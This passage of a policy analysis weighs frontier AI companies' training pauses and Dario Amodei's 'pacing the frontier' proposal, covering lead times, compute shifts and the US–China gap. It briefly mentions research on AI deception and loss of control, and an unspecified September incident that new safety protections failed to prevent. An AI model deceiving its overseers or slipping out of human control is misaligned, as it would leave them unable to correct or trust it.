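| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | 2 weeks in summer |
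| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Open-ended when announced in September |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks in summer |
| Anthropic | First training stage of its next model | At least 6 weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | Using a new frontier model to improve the next one | 14 days after training each model |

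Other companies took a median of 104 days to match OpenAI's ECI records. A two-week pause equals 13 percent of that time, and a six-week pause equals 40 percent. But some recent leads were much shorter. Google's autumn lead lasted 13 days at most, so even a two-week delay could have kept it out of first place.

Anthropic's 14-day wait probably sets its research back by much less than 14 days, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. At the paper's estimate of 9 percent per ECI point, a new model two points better would make research about 19 percent more productive, so a two-week wait would set research back by less than three days. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. By the same calculation, a 90-day wait would set research back by about 17 days. The delay would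 be far greater if a new model greatly accelerated research, which is when the wait would matter most for safety.

OpenAI's experience also shows that a pause can easily shift work instead of stopping it. New restrictions in August cut the computing power assigned to Astra-class models by 59 percent in a week. In the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analyzed, other models received about 85 percent of the computing power Astra lost, so the total hardly changed.

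OpenAI used some of the time for safety, with most of the Astra-class computing between July 20 and August 6 going to tests of new protections. Those protections were not enough to prevent the September incident only weeks later. Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety and alignment, and fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, though that count doesn't show how serious the vulnerabilities were.

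OpenAI had no public lead to lose when it shut down its training service in July, because Anthropic had been first on the ECI since June 9. OpenAI returned to first place with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, about six weeks after the shutdown. The autumn pause probably set OpenAI back more, because Google and then Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview in the spring is a better example of using a lead to be cautious. Anthropic probably had less time in first place because of the delay, but it still moved narrowly into first when it released Claude Fable 5 in June.

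Amodei points to several occasions when Anthropic gave up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices but says that at other times it doesn't. The new training delay can't settle this yet because it affects a model that Anthropic won't begin training until January at the earliest. Any loss of position would appear later in 2027.

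### Is there room to slow down?

Amodei's proposal, which he calls pacing the frontier, has three steps. First, outside evaluators would get employee-like access to each leading company to check its safety practices, training methods and models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify compliance.

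Pacing doesn't mean stopping all training. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about deception or loss of control from models that weak. He thinks current models are good enough to study, and that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

One company can't gain that much time alone. Anthropic warned in June that a unilateral pause would only change who leads, which is plausible when the closest rival is at most a few months behind. A coordinated American slowdown would depend on the larger lead over China. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argued that the United States was only "six to nine months ahead" and that every month counted. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that President Trump has also opposed slowing down because "whoever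 wins AI wins."

If China kept its current pace, a six-month lead would allow six months of delay in total. American companies could stop for six months or work at half speed for a year, and Chinese companies would catch up by the end of either period. Amodei's extra year or two is longer than that. According to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026), he accepts that the size of the American lead limits what democratic countries can do on their own, and he calls the possibility that China won't slow down the "hardest dilemma."

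But China's pace partly depends on the United States. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, and 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that every month counts.

The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies could reach today's frontier in about six and a half months with help from existing American models. To go beyond it, they would have no better American model to copy. If they relied entirely on their own computing power and methods, they would pass today's frontier only after about 13 months. This is an upper estimate, because a model that has caught up through distillation is also a better starting point for original work.

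A slowdown of a year or more would therefore put the American lead at much less risk if the United States also restricted chips and distillation. Amodei includes chip protection in the second step of his plan. Anthropic forecasts a 12- to 24-month lead with both channels closed, which is about as long as the extra time he wants.

The same restrictions could make the third step harder. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the state newspaper China Daily described the American companies' support for pacing as an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance." The newspaper also objected that a global safety framework without China would not be global. But Chinese authorities share part of Amodei's concern. The country's standards agency and internet regulator have warned that AI could develop beyond human control, and China Daily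 supported cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone.
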